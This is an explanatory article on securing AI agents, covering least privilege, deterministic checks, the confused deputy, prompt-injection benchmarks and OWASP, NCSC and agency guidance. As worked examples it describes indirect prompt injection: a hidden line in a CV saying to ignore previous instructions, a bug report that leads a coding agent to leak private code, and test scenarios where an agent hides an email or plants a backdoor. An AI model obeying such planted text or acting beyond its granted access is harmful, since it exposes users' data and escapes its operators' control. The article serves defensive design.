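# Security guidance for AI agents: minimal model privileges and privileged actions in deterministic code

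## What can go wrong when a language model is given permissions?

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop, so that the model can request actions on a computer and read the results. Agents need permissions to do work such as sorting email, searching records and writing software, and anyone who can influence the model can influence what happens under those permissions. Security bodies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advise developers to give the model only the permissions its task needs, and to have ordinary program code, not the model, authorise and carry out any action that could do serious damage. Both measures are meant to limit the damage when someone manipulates the model or it goes wrong on its own, which the advice assumes will sometimes happen.

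### How an agent works

Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. This definition is loose in one respect that matters for security, because the model does not run the tools itself. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A model takes in text and produces text. A separate program, the harness, builds the model's input, receives its tool requests and carries them out. A tool is any function the harness offers the model, such as reading a file or sending a message.

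The loop goes like this:

1. The harness puts together a text from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool request, which consists of the name of a tool and the details to run it with.
3. The harness runs the tool. If the tool has to reach a protected system, the harness or the tool presents a credential, a secret such as an access token that proves to the system what its holder may do.
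4. The harness adds the result to the earlier text and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns an answer with no tool request in it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of its tools, the shell tool, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Shell commands are typed instructions for operating a computer, and they can copy, delete or upload nearly anything the user could. A single request may set off hundreds of tool calls before the agent's final message appears. By then its main output, the edited code, is already on the user's machine.

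A builder can intervene at step 3, because for most tools the builder's own code receives the model's request before the action happens and can block it. Web search is one exception. It runs on Anthropic's servers, and the builder's program usually receives the record of a search only after the search has finished.

### Permissions and checks

A privilege, or permission, is the ability to read, change or trigger something in a computer system. A privileged action, such as deploying code or reading secrets, needs authority an outsider lacks and could cause real damage. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorisation, which grants someone access. A token partly does both for any program that presents it. If the token is available where the harness runs commands,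 every command the model requests can use it, even if the token never appears in the model's text.

A deterministic check is a rule in ordinary code that gives the same decision for the same request, without using a language model. For example, a few lines of code could refuse any upload to a repository that isn't on a fixed list. Such a rule can be badly chosen, but it makes the same mistakes every time, and a person can read and test it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a model, by contrast, can produce different outputs for the same prompt, and that a checkpoint that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets through the other 1%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would get at least one through about 63% of the time. Real attackers can do better, since they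 can also search for wording that works.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means manipulating a model through text in its input that the model treats as instructions. In the direct form, the person using the system types the text, perhaps to make a shop's chatbot ignore its rules. In the indirect form, the text is inside content that the model processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article by David C from December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does so.

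The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces prompt injection to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It adds that in the indirect form, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user. At step 4 of the agent loop, for example, the harness adds a web page or an email to the text that already holds the user's request. Harnesses label the parts of this text. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. But these labels are only one influence on the model's output, and current models enforce no firm boundary between data and instructions, which is one reason David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely.

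A builder also cannot simply forbid the model to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that, while summarising a bug report, finds that the bug depends on a second one and reads that report too. Most users would want this. A helpful detour differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. Security writers call text untrusted content if someone other than the user or operator could have written it, and most of what many agents read is untrusted.

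### A bug report with a hidden instruction

Suppose a developer keeps a program's code in a public repository on a hosting service, where anyone can read the files and report bugs. Someone reports that the program crashes when a file name contains a space, and the developer asks a coding agent to read the report and fix the bug. The agent can run shell commands and has the developer's token for the hosting service. That token gives access to the public repository and 40 private ones.

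An outsider wrote the report. The crash it describes may well be real, but the outsider also put an instruction in a part of the report that the website does not display. NIST lists this technique among the ways of concealing an injection. The developer sees an ordinary complaint about file names on the page, while the harness fetches the full text, including the hidden instruction.

The rest of the attack uses only the agent's normal loop. In the hidden passage, the outsider might have written that a correct fix depends on a settings file in the company's private code, and that the fix should include a copy of it. If the model follows these instructions, it returns a request for a shell command that downloads a private repository. The harness runs the command with the developer's token. The token is valid, so the hosting service delivers the files. A second command then posts the proposed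 fix, including the settings file, to the public repository, where the outsider can read it. Reading the private code was a privileged action, and publishing it was in effect one too. The outsider did not need to steal a password or exploit a bug in the harness or the hosting service.

A well-trained model will often ignore such a passage, but the outsider loses little by trying again with different wording or on another project. The case studies that Christodorescu and colleagues collect include attacks that began with a GitHub issue and a Jira ticket, both common forms of bug report.

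The same leak could happen without an attacker. Suppose the report is honest, but the fix keeps failing its tests because a settings file is missing. The model finds a file of the same name in a private repository, requests a copy, and includes it in the public fix, exposing the passwords in it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software-security foundation's list of risks for applications built on language models, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model malfunction. The causes it names, which Ministry of Testing's *Excessive agency* reproduces, include a harmless but poorly written prompt and a model that performs badly. A filter that caught every injection would not prevent failures from those two causes.

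### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority for the benefit of outsiders long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics about its own use there. The compiler also wrote optional debugging output to whatever file the user named.

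The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. One user gave that name as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. He concludes that the compiler had authority from both the user who started it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between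 the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. With these, a user without access to BILL would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The coding agent fits this description closely, because it can open the private repositories, the outsider cannot, and the download goes out under the developer's name. In one way the agent's position is worse than the compiler's. The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could specify which authority each should use. The agent receives the developer's sentence and the outsider's sentence in the same text, and nothing in the resulting request reliably shows which one prompted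 it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Tymshare's compiler needed to write one file in SYSX but had permission to write all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned against this with their principle of least privilege, under which a program or user should hold only the privileges necessary for the job. Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle covers mistakes as well as attacks. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

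Fixing the bug in the example requires access to one public repository and none of the 40 private ones. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, the hidden instruction could still have spoiled the fix, but the hosting service would have refused the download. It is hard to know beforehand which permissions an agent will need. A phone app's maker can list its permissions once because the app does a fixed range of things. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent's needs depend on a request the user has not yet typed, and may change with the next one.

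Complete mediation is the principle that the system checks every request for access each time a program makes it. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. Unchecked routes matter as much as outdated approvals. For example, a harness might check calls to a tool for opening repositories but let the shell tool run any command. A shell command could then bypass the check by contacting the hosting service directly.

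They also concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is the hard part for agents. The hosting service in the example checked the token on each request, but the token was the developer's whether the developer or the bug report had prompted the download.

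## Why do security bodies aim to limit damage rather than stop manipulation?

In the bug report example, the leak began when the model followed an outsider's instruction. Developers have put a lot of work into training models never to do this, but the NCSC doubts that they will ever fully succeed. Its December 2025 article explains why by comparing this kind of attack with SQL injection, an older attack that many security professionals assume is much the same.

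### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website has a search box for customer names, and the program behind it builds a command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types a name followed by some SQL can get the database to run the extra command, and perhaps to return everything it holds. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database engine never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains.

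SQL injection peaked around 2010, according to David C, and is now rare on websites. It became rare only after a decade of breaches. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

Parameterised queries work because a database processes commands and data differently, so the two can be kept separate. A language model processes all its input the same way, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens so far, whether they came from the developer's instructions or a stranger's email.

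Developers can still make injection harder by filtering out text that looks like an attack, training the model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or marking which passages are data. David C recommends some of these methods and cites Microsoft's finding that marking data makes an attack less likely to work. But he thinks they only lower the odds of a successful attack, because the underlying technology doesn't separate instructions from data. He is especially wary of filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He also tells readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection.

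He concludes that injection will remain a residual risk, meaning one that remains after all the chosen measures are in place. He advises builders to assume an attacker has direct access to the model's tools, and to use ordinary code to limit what the attacker could do with them. If a system's security cannot tolerate the residual risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

He hedges the central claim, saying that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that there is "a good chance" it never will be. The hedges are needed because the argument from next-token prediction explains why nobody can offer the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives, but doesn't settle how often a well-trained model will fail. That rate has to be measured, and a model that failed once in a billion attacks would be safe enough for most purposes.

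OWASP takes much the same position in the new edition of its risk list, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which came out in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project leaders' opening advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They advise builders to design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled. Steve Wilson, who co-founded the OWASP project behind the list, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that three years ago prompt injection had seemed largely avoidable with enough care, like SQL injection, but that he now considers it unavoidable.

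Limiting the damage can also make agents less capable. One rule that David C finds attractive would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The Record notes that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". If models could resist injection well enough without such limits, builders would have good reason to skip the limits.

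### How well do models resist injection now?

The best models have become much better at resisting manipulation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the testing company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models, most of them from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, of which 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

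*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude were falling for fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition. Part of this gain may come from familiarity, since the organisers had given each developer the attacks on its own models. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 showed no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

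These numbers depend heavily on the agent's task and how many attempts the attacker gets. The table below adds late-2025 figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and gives the share of attacks that succeeded within the stated number of attempts. The tests differ, so a higher figure in one row doesn't mean that model is weaker.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded | Source |
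|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| | 10 | 33.6% | |
| | 100 | 63% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| | 200 | 78.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated tool tasks | 150 | 13% | Kurakin and colleagues |
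| | 320 | 34% | |
| Kimi K3, same tasks | 150 | 95% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| | 320 | 99% | |

The most recent figures, for Gemini 4 Argon, come from Google's own researchers and date from November 2026. They are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve against Google's products, because the researchers switched off the separate defences that Google puts around the model. The researchers also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as getting a tutor-booking agent to log a blood pressure reading, so the model could not block an attack by detecting that an action was dangerous.

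In the same study, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts, but gave way in 13% of scenarios when another copy of itself attacked. An attack success rate near zero therefore applies to the attacker tested, and attackers will get better models too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapted to each defence got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

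Many agents also run on cheaper models than these. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models. The rate was 41.9% for a small Gemini model and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Although Haiku resisted most attacks, its score for completing users' tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

Training lowers the odds that a prompt injection succeeds, and for the best models it lowers them a lot. But nobody has yet shown a model that resists a capable attacker with plenty of time in every setting. This justifies designing systems today on the assumption that an injection may succeed, though it doesn't prove that the problem can never be solved.

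### Why do so few recorded incidents name injection?

OWASP's 2026 edition was the first to check whether injection, which is so hard to stop, is also common in incident records. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort, as Wilson told ReversingLabs. Press accounts often give only one of these numbers, which makes them look contradictory. The final ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to the incidents, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

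Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect," in which teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean examples reach a public database. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote captures what practitioners worry about, while the data captures what has already caused harm.

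Concealment may also leave some victims with nothing to report. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successful attacks, and in most of their scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

A count of incidents cannot test any of these explanations. Invicti reads the low number as a sign that the defences are working, but the number would also be low if attackers rarely tried or if practitioners overrated the risk. Telling these apart would require knowing how many attacks people attempted. If defences do keep injection out of the top ten, prevention is achieving more than OWASP's opening advice might suggest.

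Narrow permissions limit the damage from honest mistakes as well as from manipulation. Misinformation, OWASP's term for false or unsupported output that seems credible, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. When an agent bases its next action on false output, the error becomes a wrong action. Excessive agency, the entry on damaging actions, rose from sixth place to third, and the vote and the incident record agreed on that entry.

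### The arithmetic of expected loss

A low success rate can still be a problem if an agent encounters many attacks. Suppose that each time an agent reads text containing an attack, the attack has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan competition, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 99.3%, and the average number of successes is five.

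Expected loss is the number of exposures times the success rate times the damage per success. With a 0.5% success rate and £100,000 of damage per success, the expected loss over 1,000 exposures is £500,000. The table shows how the expected loss changes.

| Change | Success rate | Damage per success | Chance of at least one success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | £100,000 | 99.3% | £500,000 |
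| Halve the success rate | 0.25% | £100,000 | 91.8% | £250,000 |
| Cut the damage a hundredfold | 0.5% | £1,000 | 99.3% | £5,000 |
| Cut the success rate a hundredfold | 0.005% | £100,000 | 4.9% | £5,000 |

As the last row shows, a hundredfold cut in the attack success rate lowers the expected loss exactly as much as a hundredfold cut in the damage, and it leaves far fewer incidents to clean up. The case for limiting damage therefore depends on what a builder can change, not on the arithmetic alone. Most builders use a model that another company trained, so they can do only so much about how often it fails, but they decide what the agent's token gives access to. Narrow permissions also still limit the damage when attackers improve, whereas a low success rate may not last.

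Treating attempts as independent is only a rough approximation, and test results depart from it in both directions. If the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had been independent, a 4.7% success rate at one attempt would have become about 38% at ten and 99% at 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, presumably because almost no attack worked on some test cases. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the success rate rose faster than a constant chance per attempt would predict, reaching 34% at 320 attempts rather than about 26%. An attacker that learns from earlier attempts would produce this pattern, although with only 100 scenarios some of the difference may be luck.

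The 0.5% rate comes from a competition whose entrants had advantages that few real attackers would have. They could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Ordinary use also differs because most of what an agent reads contains no attack. If one item in 1,000 did, an agent that read 2,000 items a day would encounter 1,000 attacks in 500 days, and a company with 500 such agents would encounter that many in one day.

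### What code can rule out

Nobody can guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but a builder may be able to make a particular harmful action impossible. In the bug report example, if the agent's token covered only the public repository, the hidden instruction could fool the model every time and the private code would still be out of reach. Dave Hayes, an executive at the identity-software company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. He said a breach becomes a minor event if a fooled agent can reach one record instead of the whole database.

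The guarantee holds only if the rule is correct, the code that enforces it has no exploitable bug, and the agent has no other route to the same data. It also covers only the action the rule governs. The Gray Swan organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and an injected instruction tells it to add a backdoor, a hidden way into the program.

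An email assistant may well need permission to mark messages as read, and a coding agent has to be able to change code. Removing those permissions would prevent the attack but also stop the agent from doing its job. Some designs also restrict how much untrusted text can influence an agent's choice of action. Without such a design, the builder has to catch bad actions by reviewing the agent's work, make them easy to undo, or follow David C's advice and not use a model for the task.

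Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but fears that companies will respond by adding too many approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt so that they don't recur. His worry is reasonable for harm that an agent's permissions allow, because the same kind of request may be fine one day and damaging the next. It applies less to a token that limits which repositories the agent can access, because the hosting service can reject a request for the wrong repository without predicting the agent's behaviour. Quick detection is also too late to prevent some kinds of damage, such as the agent posting a password in public.

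## What exactly do the guidance documents ask for?

The main guidance documents on limiting an agent's permissions are not binding. OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose lists come from volunteers. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, publishes formal standards, which companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. The NCSC and its counterparts abroad are government agencies, but their publications on agents are only advice. All of these bodies recommend giving agents few permissions, but they differ on whose credentials an agent should use, whether one model can check another, and which tasks an agent should do at all.

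### OWASP's entry on prompt injection

The 2025 edition of the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (OWASP, 2024), published in November 2024, gives both halves of the advice in one measure, the fourth of seven in its entry on prompt injection (LLM01:2025). OWASP tells developers to give the application its own API tokens, which are credentials for calling other systems, and to handle the functions that use them "in code rather than providing them to the model". It also tells developers to restrict the model's access to the minimum its intended work requires.

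The phrase about code is ambiguous. On a loose reading, every harness already handles these functions in code, so even the coding agent in the bug report example would comply. On a stricter reading, which is the only one that would have helped the developer, the code would offer the model only a few narrow operations and check whether each request is allowed.

OWASP's other six measures are firm instructions in the system prompt, filters on input and output, clear marking of untrusted content, human approval for high-risk actions, deterministic code that checks the format of the model's output, and tests that treat the model as an untrusted user. OWASP presents all seven as ways to reduce the impact of injection and does not rank them. A team could therefore write a firm system prompt, add some filters and believe it had followed much of the list without checking what the agent's token gives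 access to.

### The three causes of excessive agency

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes in LLM06:2025, its entry on damaging actions. Excessive functionality means a tool can do things the task doesn't need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might pick a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. Excessive permissions means a tool has more access to another system than the task needs, as when a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also alter it. Excessive autonomy means the agent carries out high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's files, without independent confirmation.

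OWASP uses the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email to show how the causes combine. The tool behind it can also send messages, and a malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could have guarded against this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, connecting to the mail service with read-only access through OAuth (a standard way for a user to grant an application limited access to an account), or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. Read-only access is the most reliable option because the mail service itself would reject any attempt to send, even if the tool had a bug or the agent found another way to use the credential. Requiring the user to press "send" works only if the user notices something wrong.

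The entry sets out eight measures, which OWASP numbers as follows:

1. Offer the agent only the tools it needs.
2. Give each tool only the functions it needs.
3. Avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command. If the agent has to write a file, build a tool that only writes files.
4. Give each tool the fewest possible permissions on other systems. A shopping assistant may need to read a table of products, but not to change it or see other tables.
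5. Carry out each action with the permissions of the user who asked for it, and no more of those than necessary.
6. Have a person approve high-impact actions before they happen.
7. Let the system that receives a request authorise it, and check every request against policy.
8. Clean the model's inputs and outputs, and scan and test the application's code for security flaws.

OWASP's seventh measure, complete mediation, clarifies what LLM01 leaves vague by telling developers not to rely on a language model to decide whether an action is allowed. The third measure is the hardest for coding agents to follow, since most of their usefulness comes from a shell.

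According to OWASP, all eight measures "can prevent" excessive agency, while two others only limit the damage: logging and monitoring what the tools do, and capping how many actions can happen in a given time. "Prevent" here refers to the excess agency, not to prompt injection, which nobody can prevent. A malicious email can still mislead an agent with read-only access to a mailbox into writing a false summary, but the agent cannot forward anything through that account. This is why least privilege counts as prevention in LLM06, the entry on excessive agency, and as reducing the impact in LLM01, the entry on prompt injection.

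The split is less convincing for a few measures. Approval prevents damage only when the person reads the request properly, and cleaning the model's input doesn't remove any permissions. But OWASP is right to put rate limits in the weaker group. A limit of ten emails an hour would slow an attacker trying to copy a whole inbox, but one email is enough to leak a password.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

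Excessive agency rose to third place in the 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026: What Actually Changed*, by the software security testing company Citadelo (2026), reports that the document grew from 46 pages to 122, but that the measures against excessive agency changed little because its three causes are still the same. It lists the familiar advice to give agents fewer tools and narrower functions, run them with the user's own permissions, and require human approval.

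The larger changes are in the other entries. OWASP now ranks defenses against prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it calls limiting what the model may do and what its output may reach the most effective approach. It still lists filters, but ranks them lower. A team that only writes a system prompt and filters its inputs would therefore be missing OWASP's top-ranked defense.

OWASP also widened its entry on leaked system prompts to cover all model input that the user doesn't see, including tool descriptions. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice that developers should assume outsiders can discover this text and that nothing in it "should be considered a secret".

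Anyone who can get the model to repeat its system prompt can read the credentials in it, so credentials such as tokens belong in the harness or in a separate service, as LLM01 already implied in 2024.

Invicti also notes that the 2026 list now covers only models that serve as a component inside an application. For models that act on their own, with tools and memory that lasts between sessions, OWASP refers readers to a second list.

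### Least agency and the Agent Control Standard

That second list is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025. Its review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, but that doesn't make it government policy. The list introduced the principle of least agency, which extends least privilege by also limiting how freely an agent may act without a person. Suppose two coding agents have identical tokens for one repository. One stops after each change for the developer to review it, and the other makes 300 changes overnight. They have the same permissions, but the second has far more agency. Excessive autonomy was already one of the three causes in LLM06, and the new list makes limiting it a design principle.

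Larry Maccherone, the software founder who worries about too many approval steps, opposes restricting AI agents' privileges. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency," he told ReversingLabs, "pointed at the right thing." He argues that restrictions leave a company less secure, because a system can repair its own security gaps only if the AI has enough freedom to find and close them. An agent that looks for flaws does need freedom to explore the code and try out patches, but it can do both in a copy of the system, without permission to install a patch on the live one. An urgent repair may then have to wait for a person or an automated check, and Maccherone objects to this delay.

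A separate OWASP project, the AI Exchange, has a control named "least model privilege". A model only produces text, so a builder can minimise its privileges by limiting the actions that the text can trigger. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* explains that contributors edit the Exchange through a public code repository. The Exchange's advice can therefore change at any time, whereas the Top 10 lists come out in dated editions.

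OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a standard for enforcing limits on agents, whatever those limits are. The standard defines how agent platforms expose "middleware hooks" and how safety policies can work through them. A hook is a point in the agent's loop where the harness passes control to other code, for instance just before a tool runs. The policies are declarative, meaning they state what is allowed and leave the checking to the platform. A company could in principle write one policy and apply it to agents from several suppliers.

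The standard started outside OWASP. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* dates the launch to 27 May 2026 and names two people from the security company Zenity among the coordinators. OWASP (2026) announced that the standard's makers had donated it to the project by September. The standard is still new. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, written by one of the contributors, covers version 0.1.0, which has a small mandatory core and optional layers for functions such as tracking where data came from. A hook guarantees that the platform consults some policy, but a carelessly written policy could still allow everything.

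Microsoft has published a separate specification with nearly the same name and the same initials, the *Agent Control Specification*. It explains why ordinary authorisation software isn't enough for agents. Such software gives deterministic answers to structured questions about who may do what, but it doesn't model an agent's loop, so it can't determine when to step in or what information to collect first. Developers fill the gap with a patchwork of system prompts, filters and application code.

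### ETSI and the government agencies

ETSI first published its baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. They cover AI systems in general, including agents. The NCSC relied on the standard in its May 2026 guidance, which New Business reprinted. Immediately after citing the standard, the NCSC lists practical steps, beginning with giving an agent only the minimum access it needs "for the shortest time required". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* attributes these steps to the standard, but they may be the NCSC's own application of it to agents. This time limit goes further than OWASP's eight measures, none of which says that a permission should expire.

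The most detailed demands are in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, also from May 2026, which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote. It calls for each agent to have its own identity and the narrowest possible permissions, with credentials for high-impact actions issued only when needed. A central policy service should check identity and authorisation on every request. An agent must not be able to change its own privileges.

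The agencies use the example of a customer support agent to illustrate why every request should be checked. A company reviews the agent's access only when the system starts, and the software reuses that decision for later requests. An attacker then takes over a scheduling component that the company had added without much review. Because nothing checks the later requests, the attacker can reach account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

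The agencies say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval, a rule that OWASP's eight measures lack. Otherwise a hidden instruction that gets the model to delete records could also get it to treat the deletion as too minor to need approval. The agencies' examples of actions that need approval are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning traffic out of the organisation's network. Taken literally, the last example would be unworkable, because an agent doing research on the web would have to stop at every page. In practice someone has to decide in advance which destinations are safe.

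In the introduction, the agencies also write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process altogether. The rest of the document is less strict. It includes controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any, and at the end the agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand step by step. The restriction makes most sense as an initial limit that an organisation may relax once it has evidence about how its agents behave.

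Three months later, on 20 August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access among the recommendations, and Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, adds monitoring and a way to halt an agent rapidly. According to SC Magazine UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, the NCSC recommends that higher-risk applications run in a sandbox with access only to essential resources. The NCSC also warns organisations not to rely solely on built-in safeguards. It said then that it was still developing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

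NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. In *Three Standards Bodies Are Writing the Rules for Agent Infrastructure*, Blair Hayes warns that NIST's work is starting to overlap with OWASP's and that builders will have to reconcile the two. The six agencies refer readers to an older NIST publication for guidance on access. It covers zero trust, an approach in which no user or program gains access just by being inside the organisation's network.

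### The documents side by side

| Document | Date | Status | Demand on privileges | Demand on code outside the model | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM01:2025, measure 4 | Nov 2024 | Community advice | Minimum the model's work requires | Application has its own tokens; code handles the functions | Reduce the impact of injection |
| OWASP LLM06:2025 | Nov 2024 | Community advice | Fewest tools, functions and permissions; user's own access | Receiving system authorises every request | Prevent excessive agency |
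| OWASP agentic list | Dec 2025 | Community advice | Least agency, covering permissions and autonomy | Not part of the principle | Help organisations adopt agents safely |
| ETSI EN 304 223, as the NCSC applies it | Cited May 2026 | Voluntary European standard | Minimum access for the shortest time | Restrict which actions an agent can take | Set a security baseline for AI systems |
| *Careful adoption* | May 2026 | Advice from six agencies | Narrowest scope; credentials only when needed | Central policy check on each request; designers set approval points | Put containment and reversibility before efficiency |
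| Agent Control Standard 0.1.0 | May 2026 | Open specification | Left to whoever writes the policy | Platforms provide hooks for policies | Make agents transparent and controllable |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 edition | Aug 2026 | Community advice | Much as in 2025 | Restrict what the model's output can reach | Ensure nothing important breaks when a model is fooled |
| NCSC interim advice | Aug 2026 | Interim government advice | Tightly controlled access | Sandbox; rapid halt | Limit the impact of unintended or malicious activity |

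### Whose permissions should the agent use?

The documents contain three different recommendations. In LLM01, OWASP wants the application to have its own tokens. In LLM06, it wants each action to run with the permissions of the user who asked for it. The six agencies want the agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys.

An application's token is risky if it covers every user's data, because one user may then get the agent to fetch another's files. This is the confused deputy problem again, and OWASP's example is a document tool whose login account can read everyone's files. Using the requester's permissions solves that problem, but it would not have protected the developer in the bug report example, whose access included the private repositories.

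A separate identity shows in the logs that the agent acted, and lets a company cut off the agent without locking out an employee. However, the agent may use its permissions to do something that the person asking isn't allowed to do. In the agencies' example, an insider who has no right to delete firewall logs asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the logs. The agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it.

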